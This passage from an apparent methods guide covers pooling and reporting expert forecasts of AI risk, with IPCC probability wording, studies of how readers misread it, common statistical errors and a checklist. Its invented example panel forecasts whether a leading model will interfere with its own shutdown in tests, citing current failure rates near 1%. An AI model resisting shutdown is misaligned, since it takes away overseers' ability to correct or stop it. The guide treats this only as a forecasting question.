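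Across all the questions that let experts express their uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. For work hours, the share from individual uncertainty fell from 65% in forecasts for 2025 to 53% in forecasts for 2030, so disagreement grew faster than uncertainty.

The even split probably overstates the role of disagreement, because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In the studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 80% ranges contained the truth only 68.1% of the time. If LEAP's experts are equally overconfident and their uncertainty follows a bell curve, the variance within each expert's forecast should be about 1.65 times as large. Uncertainty within experts would then account for about 61% of the total variance instead of 49%.

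Some apparent disagreement may also come from misreading. The institute dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because respondents had interpreted it in opposite ways. If it had kept the question, these different readings would have counted as variance between experts. The institute acknowledges that the outer parts of the pooled distributions are also unreliable. No expert described the shape of the lowest or highest quarter of their forecast, so those shapes come from the fitted curve.

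LEAP's charts can also mislead a hasty reader because they show the spread of the experts' medians, which leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of those medians runs from 9% to 30%, and is therefore narrower than the pooled range. The institute warns that these bands are not confidence intervals and reports the pooled range separately.

A similar calculation can show where a disagreement comes from. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups, including economists and AI company employees, how AI would affect the American economy. The experts' disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast they expected AI to progress. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place,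 so research meant to narrow it should start with the economic effects.

### Putting probabilities into words

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words. The best-known attempt to standardise those words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales.

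The first scale, confidence, runs from "very low" to "very high". It depends on the evidence, which authors rate as limited, medium or robust, and on the level of agreement, which they rate as low, medium or high. The second scale is likelihood. Unlike confidence, it expresses a probability, and each of its terms has a fixed range.

| Likelihood term | Probability | Narrowest fit for the example panel |
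|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | – |
| Very likely | 90–100% | F |
| Likely | 66–100% | E |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | D, and the mean |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | The median |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | A, B and C |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | – |

The panel's mean and median fall under different likelihood terms, so switching between two reasonable pooling rules would change "unlikely" to "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues would probably not want either term here. They reserve likelihood terms for findings in which authors have high or very high confidence, and they warn that "about as likely as not" should never stand for a lack of knowledge. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they advise authors to say so. That would describe the example panel accurately, but a funder would learn much less from it than from the six answers.

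Their other advice suits an alignment panel better. Authors should write down their own assessments before a group discussion, as the example panel did, and decide early where to describe a range of views and where to give a collective view. They should also give a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to each finding.

### How readers misread the words

Each person uses "likely" fairly consistently, but people differ in what they mean by it. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take it to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. Publishing official definitions helps only a little. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that people's interpretations differed significantly from the IPCC's even when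 they had the definitions.

The psychologist David Budescu and other colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, with nearly 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the authors intended in each. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) explains that every sample interpreted the probability terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Readers would therefore tend to see a "very unlikely" catastrophe as more probable than the authors meant, and a "very likely" success as less probable.

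Half the experiment tested a simple remedy. Some participants could consult a table of definitions, while others saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". With the table, 27% of estimates fell within the official range, compared with 40% when the numbers appeared beside the words. The table helped so little partly because participants opened it only about one time in eight.

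*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting probability phrases on 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports. It measured how far the range each reader assigned to a phrase overlapped with the official range. For example, if the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader gives 1–15%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range added in brackets. Adding a link to a table or a pop-up definition instead made little difference.

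The intelligence scale may also be easier to understand, because its categories do not overlap. On the IPCC scale, "likely" officially covers 66% to 100%, but a reader could reasonably assume it stops where "very likely" begins. Budescu recommends categories that do not overlap and that match ordinary usage, always with the numbers beside them.

IPCC authors have trouble with the system too. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who contribute to IPCC reports and found that their interpretations only partly matched the guidance. The experts gave wider ranges for "likely" and "very unlikely" when those terms were paired with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". In earlier interviews, some IPCC authors had described the two scales as interchangeable. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three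 later IPCC reports, notes that critics still found the distinctions between the scales unclear.

Alignment organisers have numbers from their respondents and can print them, so they do not need to repeat this experiment with a scale of their own. If the summary also describes a number in words, the same sentence should always include the number.

### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

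Bengio and colleagues describe disagreement about loss of control almost entirely in words. They write that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be severe. They give no number for either group, so "some" could mean three people or most of the field. An expert who gives loss of control a 1% chance could belong to either group, depending on what counts as implausible.

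This caution is defensible because nobody has a representative sample of experts on loss of control, and newspapers would probably quote any average without mentioning its limitations. Bengio and colleagues also explain why the experts disagree, which is more useful than a percentage alone. But they could have privately asked each of the more than 100 experts who contributed to their work for a probability, then printed the answers. That would have shown the spread within a known group without claiming to represent everyone else.

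Experts in AI forecasting and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress will speed up so much that two years bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Reporting the two groups separately is better than merging them, but the medians come without any measure of spread, so readers cannot tell whether the groups' estimates largely overlap.

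Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which they developed with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In these scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They describe all four as plausible but give no probabilities. This helps governments prepare for more than one future, but some readers will assume that each scenario has a 25% chance.

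### Common errors

The most basic error is to present a shared belief as a measured frequency. The example panel's mean does not imply that 36% of advanced AI systems will resist shutdown, or that tests have found such a rate. Keith pointed out that the share of experts who hold a view is also not the probability that the view is true. LEAP's first report made a related mistake by presenting predicted vote shares as probabilities.

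A narrow spread doesn't prove that a view is correct, because people who agree may share the same error. Agreement can also come from how consensus is defined. The MIT Delphi study, for example, counted ratings within one point of the median on a five-point scale as agreement.

Margins of error cause a similar confusion. If 2,400 people gave answers with the same spread as the example panel's, the mean would be 36% with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. That margin shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion. Individual answers would still range from 2% to 90%, and the average opinion could be far from the truth.

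Agreement scales do not measure probability. In Field's survey, respondents gave "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" a mean rating of 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 44% of the way up the scale, but it does not mean they saw a 44% chance of success.

Organisers also lose information when they merge neutral answers with uncertain ones. Suppose four people answer 10%, two answer 50% and four choose "don't know". The mean of the six probabilities is 23%. Recording each "don't know" as 50% raises the mean to 34%, above the funder's 30% threshold, even though nobody raised their estimate.

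An overall average can hide a small group with very different views, such as the seven or so safety researchers in Field's survey. Leaving out their result would have hidden the survey's sharpest contrast, but writing that "safety researchers reject the claim" would have implied that these few people represented the whole profession. The organisers should report the group's result with its size, unless doing so would reveal who said what.

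### A model one-page report

The following report is about the example panel, and everything in it is invented.

*Will a leading AI model fail a shutdown test by the end of 2028?*

In November 2026, six researchers privately gave the probability of this statement:

> By 31 December 2028, a named outside evaluator will publish a test in which a flagship model from one of three named companies, told plainly to allow its shutdown, interferes with the shutdown in more than 1% of runs.

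Each circle is a researcher's best estimate, and each line runs from their lowest probability to their highest.

```
   0%        20%       40%       60%       80%       100%
A  -o-
B  --o-----
C   ----o----------
D          ------------o---------------
E                        -------------o-------
F                                        -------o---
```

Three of the six researchers gave 10% or less, and the other three gave 40% or more. The mean, which the organisers chose in advance as the main figure, is 36%, and the median is 25%. About half the variance comes from the researchers' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. All six count equally because none has a track record on relevant test questions.

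Respondents with low estimates expect companies to fix the problem before an outside test, or think that a plain instruction already prevents most failures. One of them doubts that the evaluator will publish a suitable test in time, and would answer 25% if that were certain. Respondents with high estimates point out that current failure rates are close to the 1% threshold, that training on longer tasks may teach models to keep going, and that only one model has to fail.

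One experiment could narrow the gap between C, who gave 10%, and E, who gave 70%. An outside evaluator would look for evidence that training on longer tasks makes interference more common. If the evaluator finds none, C expects to move to 5% and E to 25%. If the evaluator does find such evidence, C expects to move to 30% and E to 85%.

The organisers invited ten researchers. One declined because the question seemed alarmist, one declined for lack of time, and two did not reply. Two of the six who answered gave more than 50%. Among all ten, the number who would give more than 50% could be from two to six.

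The statement is about a published test of models available by 2028, so the answers are not estimates of the probability that people will lose control of far more capable systems. The full definitions, written reasons and answers from each round are in an appendix.

### A checklist for judging someone else's report

The first two checks matter most because readers cannot reconstruct a missing question or find out who refused to answer it, though they can sometimes work out a missing median or spread from published data.

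1. Does the report print the exact question, including its definitions, deadline and any conditions?
2. How many people did the organisers invite from each group, how many answered, and why did the others decline?
3. Did respondents answer alone before they saw anyone else's view?
4. Can readers see the individual answers, or at least a histogram or quartiles?
5. Does each range show one person's uncertainty, the spread of opinions, both combined, or the margin of error of an average?
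6. Would another reasonable pooling rule change the decision, and did the organisers choose theirs in advance?
7. Is each percentage a probability, a share of respondents or a prediction of how people will vote?
8. What did the organisers do with "don't know" and neutral answers?
9. Would people on each side accept the report's account of their reasons, and does it name evidence that would change their minds?
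10. When will anyone be able to check the forecast, and who will do it?
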